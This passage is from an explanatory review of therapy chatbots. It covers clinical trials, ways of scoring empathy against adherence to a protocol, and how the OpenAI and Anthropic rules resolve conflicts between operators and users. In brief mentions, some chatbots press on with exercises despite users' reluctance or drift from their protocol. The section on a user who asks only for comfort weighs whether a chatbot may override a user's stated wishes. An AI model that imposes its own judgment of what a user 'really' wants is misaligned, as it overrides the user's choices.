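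CRBot also missed less obvious signs of how users felt. It treated "maybe" as agreement, although a hesitant "maybe" is often closer to a no. When one user gave a series of short, uninterested answers, it carried on with the exercise. The therapists in Castonguay and colleagues' study had also pressed on with patients who didn't accept the treatment. A rater who only counted steps could miss the problem in both cases.

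One professional noted that CRBot sometimes challenged anger that could have been a healthy response to another person's behaviour. This criticism also applies to Li and Shih's experiment, in which every fall in anger counted as an improvement. An employee whose manager has taken credit for their work may need to complain, and a sympathetic explanation of the manager's behaviour could make them less likely to do so.

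Wang and colleagues don't report whether users felt better or how they rated CRBot. The transcripts show how real users reacted to the exercise, but not whether a short answer meant boredom, disagreement or a lack of time.

### Empathic feedback and completion

In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues tested whether automatic feedback would help people keep using a longer programme. They randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to online CBT with AI feedback, the same programme without it, or a waiting list. The programme had six weekly sessions, each with a video and an exercise for testing unhelpful thoughts.

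The AI was an older language-processing system, not a generative chatbot, and its developers had trained it on 28,718 records from earlier users. An animated character gave empathic messages with matching facial expressions. The system also offered advice on the exercise, such as pointing out when a user had entered a feeling in the space for a thought. In the version without AI, the character kept a neutral expression and gave generic responses such as "Uh-huh".

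Only about half of the people in each group did the exercise in the first week. By the sixth week, this had fallen to around 30% without AI feedback and a little over 40% with it. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, this is good evidence that the feedback as a whole helped people continue.

AI feedback did not make participants less depressed than the other groups. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Three months after the programme, the average scores were 7.37 with AI feedback, 7.17 without it and 7.86 on the waiting list. None of the differences was statistically reliable. Many participants had only mild symptoms to begin with, and more than half of each treatment group attended fewer than three sessions, so the programme had little chance to show a benefit.

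In a further analysis, people who received empathic feedback in the first week had about ten times the odds of taking part in later weeks. For advice, the odds were 2.4 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to So and colleagues, this suggests that empathic feedback was what kept people engaged.

That conclusion goes too far. The feedback responded to what users entered, so someone who skipped the exercise in the first week could not have received any, and was probably more likely to skip it later. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, initial depression and several other differences, but they don't list first-week participation among them. The advice may also have gone mostly to people struggling with the form, which would make it look less useful than it was. To isolate the effect of empathy, the researchers would have needed to assign some people to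 empathic feedback alone and others to advice alone.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

A structured treatment can lose more users than an ordinary chatbot does. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small feasibility trial with 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, which helps people set a goal and find small steps towards it. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. A control group used neither.

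In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all the sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's format may have put some people off. Its fixed schedule and reliance on one type of therapy may have made the sessions repetitive. But the researchers also mention that ChatMind users needed a promotional code to get started and that ChatGPT may have been easier to use, so the difference may not mean that people prefer a sympathetic conversation to a structured treatment.

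The researchers also measured completion differently in each group. They used the app's records to check whether ChatMind users had started enough sessions, but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm each week that they had done their part. Those users may have overstated what they did, so the true gap could be smaller than 23 percentage points.

Depression scores fell by about 2.5 points more in each chatbot group than in the control group. The trial detected no difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Missing data are another weakness. According to the paper's text, 28 of the 44 ChatMind users completed the final survey, but a table gives the number as 15.

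This result doesn't show that comfort works as well as an intervention. The researchers told participants in the ChatGPT group to treat it as an AI therapist, so ChatGPT may well have suggested practical steps or other ways of seeing a problem. Nobody rated how empathetic either chatbot was or how closely it followed a treatment. The trial compares two products that probably differed in both respects.

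### Effects on depression across trials

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, reviewed 11 randomised trials with 2,220 people. (This is a different team from the one that developed TherapyGym.) On average, depression improved by 0.46 standard deviations more with a chatbot than in the control groups. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 standard deviations more improvement to 0.10 less, so the trials don't establish that chatbots helped.

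Much of the uncertainty comes from how widely the results varied. In one small trial, Woebot, an early CBT chatbot, had an effect of 3.30 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for any treatment of depression. When the researchers adjusted for small trials that might have gone unpublished, the average improvement fell to 0.13. Most of the chatbots also did not use large language models, so the results may be of little use for judging current chatbots.

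The evidence on stress looks more encouraging. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, pooled six studies and found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). The review does not contradict the result for depression, because its participants and outcomes were different.

Huang and colleagues also rated how emotionally responsive each chatbot was, based on its published description. People given highly responsive chatbots had about three times the odds of completing the programme as people in the control groups, while those given less responsive ones completed it at about the same rate as controls. Depression improved by 0.63 standard deviations in the trials of highly responsive chatbots and by 0.42 in the others, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Empathy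 therefore seems more closely linked to completion than to recovery, as in So and colleagues' trial.

The link between sympathetic replies and completion could have other causes, because the researchers compared separate trials. A chatbot with sympathetic replies may also have had better reminders or more motivated users. XiaoE, one of the responsive chatbots, scored highly on all six features the researchers rated. Completion was also higher in trials of chatbots with structured, well-timed feedback, so the meta-analysis does not support the idea that structure by itself drives people away.

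The 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the United States, compared people who used the chatbot with people on a waiting list. This design can test whether having Therabot is better than waiting for it. It can't separate the effect of Therabot's supportive conversation from the effect of its therapeutic techniques, because users received both and people on the waiting list received neither.

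### Varying empathy and the intervention separately

None of these chatbot studies varied empathy and the intervention independently. Li and Shih came closest, but they gave every participant reappraisal. A trial could do this by adapting the design Nils and Rimé used with human listeners and randomly assigning people to four versions of the same chatbot.

| | No reappraisal | Reappraisal |
|---|---|---|
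| **Neutral tone** | Asks what happened and lets the person talk | Guides the person through the exercise politely |
| **Expressed empathy** | Asks what happened, validates the feeling and offers comfort | Guides the person through the same exercise, validates the feeling and offers comfort |

The four versions should send about the same number of messages of similar length, so that extra text can't explain the results. Raters who don't know the purpose of the trial should check the transcripts, because a chatbot meant only to comfort might tell someone that a failure wasn't their fault, accidentally giving them some reappraisal. Participants would rate the conversation right afterwards, and the researchers would measure their symptoms and beliefs again days or weeks later.

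Let *N* be the average improvement with the neutral chatbot, *E* with empathy alone, *R* with reappraisal alone and *B* with both. Reappraisal improves recovery by *R* − *N* without empathy and by *B* − *E* with it. The difference between these two figures is the interaction:

interaction = (*B* − *E*) − (*R* − *N*)

If empathy and task adherence both help and their interaction is close to zero, each adds about the same benefit whether or not the other is present.

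| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Only reappraisal improves recovery | Comfort may make the conversation more pleasant, but the exercise does the lasting work |
| Only empathy improves recovery | The exercise adds little, as supporters of common factors might expect |
| The interaction is positive | Empathy makes reappraisal more effective, perhaps because people are readier to reconsider a belief once they feel understood |
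| The interaction is negative | Comfort weakens the exercise, or either quality alone already achieves most of the possible improvement |
| All four groups improve equally | Talking, writing or the passage of time may explain the improvement |

Empathy might improve people's recovery even if it makes no difference within a single session, because people may return to a warmer chatbot more often and so do more of the exercises. A trial lasting several weeks could test this by recording exercise completion as well as symptoms. It should also include a group with no chatbot. Otherwise, if all four chatbot groups improved equally, there would be no way to tell whether any version was better than nothing.

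The interaction between empathy and reappraisal would be the hardest part to measure. In a trial with four equal groups, estimating it as precisely as the average effect of either one takes four times as many people. Anger scores in Li and Shih's experiment varied enough that a similar study would need nearly 4,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.26 points, the size of validation's effect under the AI label. Researchers could recruit that many people for one online conversation, but finding that many patients and following them through a course of treatment would be much harder.

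## Designing and testing a supportive assistant

Developers have to decide how to score and build supportive chatbots before anyone has run a trial like that. They can draw on existing studies, although most of the evidence comes from mental health support and every choice has a drawback.

### Combining the two scores

Asking raters for one overall score is cheap, but a low score doesn't tell a developer what to fix. A warm opening can also raise it when the reply leaves out the exercise. A weighted sum at least makes the trade-off explicit:

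score = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *E*

*A* is the score for task adherence and *E* the score for empathy, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The developer chooses *w*, the weight given to adherence. If *w* is 0.5, the result is the ordinary average.

Suppose raters use Zhan and colleagues' scales to score three replies to the user who blames themselves for the failed launch. One reply only comforts, one only reappraises, and one does both passably. These scores are invented.

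| Reply | Empathy (1–5) | Adherence (1–10) | Both rescaled (0–1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 5 | 2 | 1.00 and 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Reappraisal only | 2 | 8 | 0.25 and 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 0.50 and 0.56 | 0.53 |

The comforting reply has the highest average score, although it does almost none of the reappraisal. If the operator instead requires at least 3 for empathy and 5 for adherence, only the reply that both comforts and reappraises passes.

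No choice of the weight *w* would have put the balanced reply alone in first place, because a weighted sum lets a very high score on one scale make up for a very low score on the other. The comforting reply wins when *w* is below 9/17 (about 0.53), the reply that only reappraises wins when *w* is above it, and all three tie at exactly 9/17.

A minimum on each scale prevents that, but someone has to set the pass marks, and Fairburn and Cooper found that nobody had validated the ones used for therapists. Raters also make mistakes. If they are equally likely to err in either direction on each scale, a reply that deserves exactly the pass mark on both will pass only about one time in four. Minimums also can't rank two replies that both pass, but a developer can apply the minimums first and then compare the averages of the remaining replies. Graded scores are more useful for training, because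 with only pass or fail scores, a model that fails every time would get the same reward every time and have nothing to learn from.

Reporting both scales leaves the decision to the reader. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly gives a separate safety score for each kind of sensitive content. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, where higher is better. Its average over 12 of the categories was about 0.74, which would have mostly hidden both low scores. By October, the two scores had risen to 0.926 and 0.976.

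Separate averages for empathy and task adherence may not show how often a single reply has both qualities. If 80% of a chatbot's replies pass a test of empathy and 80% pass a test of adherence, the share that passes both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Developers should report that share as well.

### Making the scores measure different things

Scoring empathy and adherence separately is of little use if a rater's overall impression of a reply determines both scores. Having different raters score each scale removes the most direct route for this halo effect and lets each group judge what it knows best. Clinicians can check the steps of an intervention, while users, or people like them, can say whether they would feel understood. This requires roughly twice as many raters. Clinicians scoring adherence will still see the warm phrases, so a developer could remove those phrases from a sample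 of replies and check whether the adherence scores change.

Model judges also need a separate check for each quality they score, because a judge that does well on one may do poorly on another. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) describes models that scored therapists' empathy, their exploration of the client's situation, and several other features of a session. Agreement with human raters ranged from 0.45 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

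Reply length can distort either score. The simplest control is to give every version the same word limit and check that its replies stay within it. But a tight limit creates a conflict that a looser one might not, so testing at two limits makes sense. If a chatbot omits the reappraisal at 40 words but includes it at 120, the operator may only need to raise the limit.

Criteria should describe things a rater can find in the text. For the missed launch, the adherence questions could be:

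- Does the reply address the claim that it was all the user's fault?
- Does it ask about at least one other possible cause?
- Does it leave open how much of the blame belongs to the user?
- Does it give the user a question to answer or a step to take?

For expressed empathy, raters could check whether the reply mentions what happened and acknowledges how the user feels. "It wasn't your fault" would fail the third adherence question, but a rater asked only whether the reply "supports reappraisal" might pass it. The clinicians in Lamm's study answered a similarly broad question and gave the model and the therapists the same score.

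A chatbot can complete every item on a checklist and still annoy the user, and the number of reflections it offers is a poor measure of whether they helped. Raters therefore also need a question about how well the steps fit the particular user, though they will probably agree less on this than on the checklist items.

### Instructions, scripts and trackers

Writing principles into the prompt is the easiest way to get an intervention into a chatbot's replies, and in Zhan and colleagues' study it usually raised empathy too. Instructions can also teach a chatbot restraint. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to follow CBT strategies. When clients found it hard to take part, it could pause and wait until they were ready, whereas a chatbot that follows every unanswered question with another would keep pressing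 them.

*A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* recommends that therapists help write these instructions, turning techniques such as open questioning and empathic reflection into precise wording. Its description of the resulting prompt as an "ethical governor" that ensures suitable replies is too optimistic. The framework is a proposal, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues found that their chatbot strayed from its protocol when they gave it more freedom. Under a prompt, the model still determines when to start each step and whether the step is finished.

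With a fixed script, the model no longer makes those decisions and only words the questions and responds to the answers. Users of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' stress chatbot liked how this organised their thoughts, but some had to answer questions they had already answered. Limbic, a mental health software company, used a related approach in its Limbic Care app, where a constrained language model delivers set cognitive behavioural therapy materials as a conversation. Limbic's *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* reports a six-week randomised trial with 540 adults in the United States, in which the app increased engagement compared with digital workbooks. This is a reason to prefer a conversation to a worksheet, but the trial did not compare a scripted chatbot with a freer one.

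A second model that tracks the phase of the session, as in Herbener and colleagues' study, can allow a looser conversation that still reaches the intervention before time runs out. The tracker adds cost and another possible source of error. It may move the session on too early because ten minutes have passed and the user has said "maybe". It also can't make the chatbot better at picking out the belief worth testing, which Herbener and colleagues' chatbot did badly.

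None of these methods requires retraining the model to sound warmer, which in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments made models less accurate.

### An added reasoning layer

Limbic also sells a more ambitious design called the "Limbic Layer", a separate clinical system that works alongside an ordinary language model and guides its replies. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*.

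The study's 227 participants had live, unscripted therapy sessions with a language model on its own (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had led each session.

Limbic reports that sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on the CTRS than sessions with a model alone, and also higher than the therapists' sessions. The improvement was similar for all four models and extended to every quality the clinicians rated, including empathy, guided discovery and session structure. In comparisons on core clinical criteria, clinicians preferred the layered version to the model alone 83% of the time.

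If these results hold up, they are good evidence that a system can improve technique without losing empathy. The result for guided discovery is especially notable because the chatbots in Herbener and colleagues' and Iftikhar and colleagues' studies both struggled with it. But a good overall impression could also raise the score on every item of the scale. The percentage alone also doesn't show how good the sessions were, since a 43% increase would raise a score of 28 to 40, the usual pass mark, but a score of 20 only to about 29.

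The clinicians preferred the layer to human therapists, but participants' ratings of the two were statistically indistinguishable. Session ratings can't show whether the clinicians noticed skill that the participants missed or rewarded textbook CBT that made no difference to the person receiving it.

The researchers also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app, some of whom were seeing a therapist in England's NHS Talking Therapies service. Among users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The layer is most active in structured therapeutic sessions and least active in open conversation, so the users with the most exposure also did the most structured work. Only the session ratings come from a randomised comparison, so these users may also have been more motivated, or less unwell, before they started.

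The authors also have a commercial interest in the result. The newsletter Therapist Brief points out that the paper's lead affiliations are with Limbic, which built the system. Limbic's press release about the study, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, says the company is backed by venture capital. Blind rating protects against some bias, but not against a company's choices about what to compare and what to emphasise. The layer is also proprietary, according to Limbic's *Our Science*, so another operator can buy it but can't easily find out which part of it works.

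An operator without that budget would do best to start with written principles and test them with difficult users. A script or tracker is worth adding if the chatbot keeps losing track of where it is in the conversation. If it keeps track but picks the wrong belief to work on, a script or tracker won't help much, but some form of added reasoning may help.

### Validate first, intervene second

Many guides to supportive conversation recommend acknowledging a person's feelings before trying to change anything. This advice is plausible and matches how dialectical behaviour therapists work. Li and Shih also found that adding validation to reappraisal reduced anger further. But their chatbot combined the two in the same conversation, as did Nils and Rimé's listeners, and neither experiment compared validating first with validating later. The evidence therefore supports including both more than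 it supports any particular order.

A chatbot told to validate the user's feelings before offering an exercise may never get to the exercise. A user who feels better after two sympathetic messages may leave, and a model told to wait until the user feels heard can postpone the exercise indefinitely. An operator can limit this risk by putting a short validation and the first question of the exercise in the same message, or by specifying how many messages may pass before the chatbot offers the exercise. Either limit will sometimes be wrong for the user.

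Active exposure is an exception to the rule. Once the patient is recounting the memory, a comforting message before each step could become the reassurance they are learning to do without. Most of the validation belongs before the exercise, when the therapist explains that it will be frightening, and afterwards, when the two of them discuss it. The patient and clinician can agree beforehand on what the chatbot will do if the patient asks for reassurance, and on a word that stops the exercise. If its instructions include this agreement, the chatbot doesn't have to guess whether "I can't do this" is part of the exercise or a request to stop.

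A user may only want to be heard. Someone whose father died last week may have no harsh judgement to re-examine, and a chatbot that looks for one will seem obtuse. Other users do have one but don't want to discuss it at that moment.

### Asking what the user wants

After acknowledging the launch, the chatbot could ask, "Would it help to talk about how today went, or to look at whether all of this was really down to you?" This takes one sentence and avoids an exercise the user would have refused. It also gives the user a say in the task, which is part of a good therapeutic alliance.

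The main argument against asking users what they want is that they will tend to choose comfort, although reframing did more for recovery in Nils and Rimé's experiment. A chatbot that always follows the first answer may therefore give users what they like but seldom what helps them recover. However, patients may accept more demanding work than therapists expect, so a chatbot that never offers the exercise also denies them that choice.

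It seems a reasonable compromise for the chatbot to ask once whether the user wants to talk or try reappraisal, and to treat the answer as applying only to that moment. If the user chooses to talk, the chatbot listens and mentions that reappraisal is still available. The next day might be a better time to offer it, since the calm from talking has probably worn off. That would require a follow-up message, and an operator who sends many of these may do more to get users in the habit of returning to the app than to help them recover.

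A chatbot shouldn't ask every user to choose from a menu. A menu doesn't help someone in immediate danger, and a person who opens an app labelled as a CBT exercise has already chosen. The chatbot still needs a way to respond if that person changes their mind.

### What the developers' rules say

A model's developer has usually published rules about whether the operator's instructions or the user's wishes should prevail when they conflict. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and revised them in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published its rules for Claude as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

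OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Its own rules come first, then those of "developers" (the businesses this reference calls operators), then those of users. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since updated, a model should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. A later message can replace an earlier one only if both have the same rank. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

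OpenAI's revision adds a passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, that tells the model to consider "not only what the user appears to want immediately" but also how they might respond to more information or time to reflect. It also warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise a consideration the user has missed, but it may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. A chatbot could therefore offer reappraisal to someone who asked for comfort, but it couldn't impose the exercise on the grounds that the user would be grateful later.

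Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "care," one of the revision's five core values, as attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This is closer to competence than to warmth or expressed empathy. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and the assistant is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. Mowshowitz objects that the company also removed "kindness" and "love humanity," which he says were never just matters of style. These changes give operators a reason to specify the tone they want.

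OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" and should guide them to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. OpenAI also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests.

Anthropic likewise tells Claude to lean towards the operator when the operator's and user's goals conflict, unless that would mean, for example, harming users, deceiving them in ways that damage their interests, or "preventing users from getting help they urgently need". Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but may not make it work against them. Askell and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, which Claude should simply follow. But Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look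 elsewhere.

Claude should consider how users will fare in the long run as well as what they want now, without being paternalistic. It may provide emotional support to someone who relies on it while showing that it cares about them having other support. Anthropic also worries that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when emotions came up, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. BN and colleagues made a similar complaint about chatbots that bring up crisis lines during exercises.

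Two of Anthropic's honesty rules apply to earlier examples. Claude should not tell even white lies, which rules out saying "it wasn't your fault" when it doesn't know whose fault it was. It should also never deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. Li and Shih's chatbot calmed people more when it was presented as "Emily Carter" than when it was labeled an AI, but an operator could not have Claude pose as a human to get that benefit.

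### A user who asks only for comfort

Suppose an operator instructs a chatbot to help users reconsider self-blame, and the user with the failed launch writes, "Please just listen." The operator's instruction has priority under both sets of rules, but it doesn't require the chatbot to help the user reconsider in its very next message. Both companies want models to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording, and a clinician who wrote this one would probably not want the chatbot to lecture someone who had just asked it to listen.

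The chatbot could therefore listen for a few messages and offer the exercise later without disobeying the operator or the user. If the operator has built a tool that only does reappraisal, the chatbot should be honest with the user about that under Anthropic's rules. An operator can remove most of the conflict by writing "if the user declines, listen, and offer the exercise once more before the end", which also gives raters a definite behavior to score.

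A chatbot has serious reasons to hold to the protocol. People who are upset want relief, but treatment often requires something else. Therapists who give in to every sign of reluctance drift away from treatments that work. The user may also have chosen the programme when calmer, in which case the protocol reflects their own earlier decision as well as the operator's. A clinician who has prescribed a chatbot also needs to know what it will do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the chain of command partly by arguing that a model shouldn't choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

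One reason to let the user redirect the chatbot is that the operator wrote the instruction before knowing anything about this user. The betrayed wife in Castonguay and colleagues' study thought the exercise missed the point, and she may have been right. Adults are also entitled to decline help, and a chatbot has less standing to insist than a therapist who knows them. If it insists anyway, they can close the app and get neither comfort nor reappraisal.

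The second case is stronger for ordinary self-blame, because postponing a reappraisal by a day does little harm, and the operator may lose a user by pressing it on someone who has refused. When a patient has agreed to exposure with a clinician, the first case is stronger, because stopping whenever the patient is frightened defeats the purpose of the exposure. The patient should still be able to stop by the means agreed beforehand.

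A user can turn down the exercise or redirect the conversation, but the chatbot doesn't have to agree with them. If they ask, "So you agree it was all my fault?", it should still answer that it can't know that from what they have told it. OpenAI's revised rules let users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, such as the best case for their side of an argument. The model should not infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear.

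### A user in danger

If the same user writes that they can't see a reason to be alive tomorrow, the assistant should stop the reappraisal. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to human life, and an operator can't turn that off, even to keep a session on schedule.

OpenAI's 2025 rules include a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Mowshowitz found this part of the document unchanged in the revision. The commitment applies to OpenAI's own consumer products, and the company encourages but does not require businesses that build on its models to follow it. Operators should therefore write and test their own emergency instructions, whichever model they use.

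They can also place a separate check in front of the chatbot, which sends a fixed message with local emergency numbers when a user seems to be at risk. This makes the wording dependable, but the check can be wrong about the risk, just as the chatbot can. A check triggered by alarming words could easily interrupt a patient who is recounting a past danger as part of exposure. There would be fewer such false alarms if the check took into account that an agreed exposure exercise was under way. But it might then also be slower to detect that a patient really is in danger, so a clinician should be available during the exercise.

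### Testing the difficult turns

An operator can test these decisions by writing conversations in which the user does something the protocol doesn't cover. The operator has to decide the right response before seeing what the chatbot writes, because raters may otherwise penalise the chatbot for abandoning an exercise when it was right to do so.

| What the user does | What should earn full marks for adherence |
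|---|---|
| Accepts the exercise | Takes the next step and responds to the answer |
| Writes "please just listen" | Listens, and offers the exercise again later |
| Says the exercise misses the point | Asks about the objection before going on |
| Asks for reassurance during agreed exposure | Follows the plan made before the exercise |
| Mentions wanting to die | Stops the exercise, asks about the danger and gives emergency contacts |

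Raters can then score empathy separately in every row. Warmth seems to have mattered less to the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study once the user was suicidal, so the pass mark for empathy may need to be lower in the last row. Each test should run for several messages after the difficult turn, because a chatbot that listens when asked may never mention the exercise again, and that failure won't show until the conversation is nearly over.
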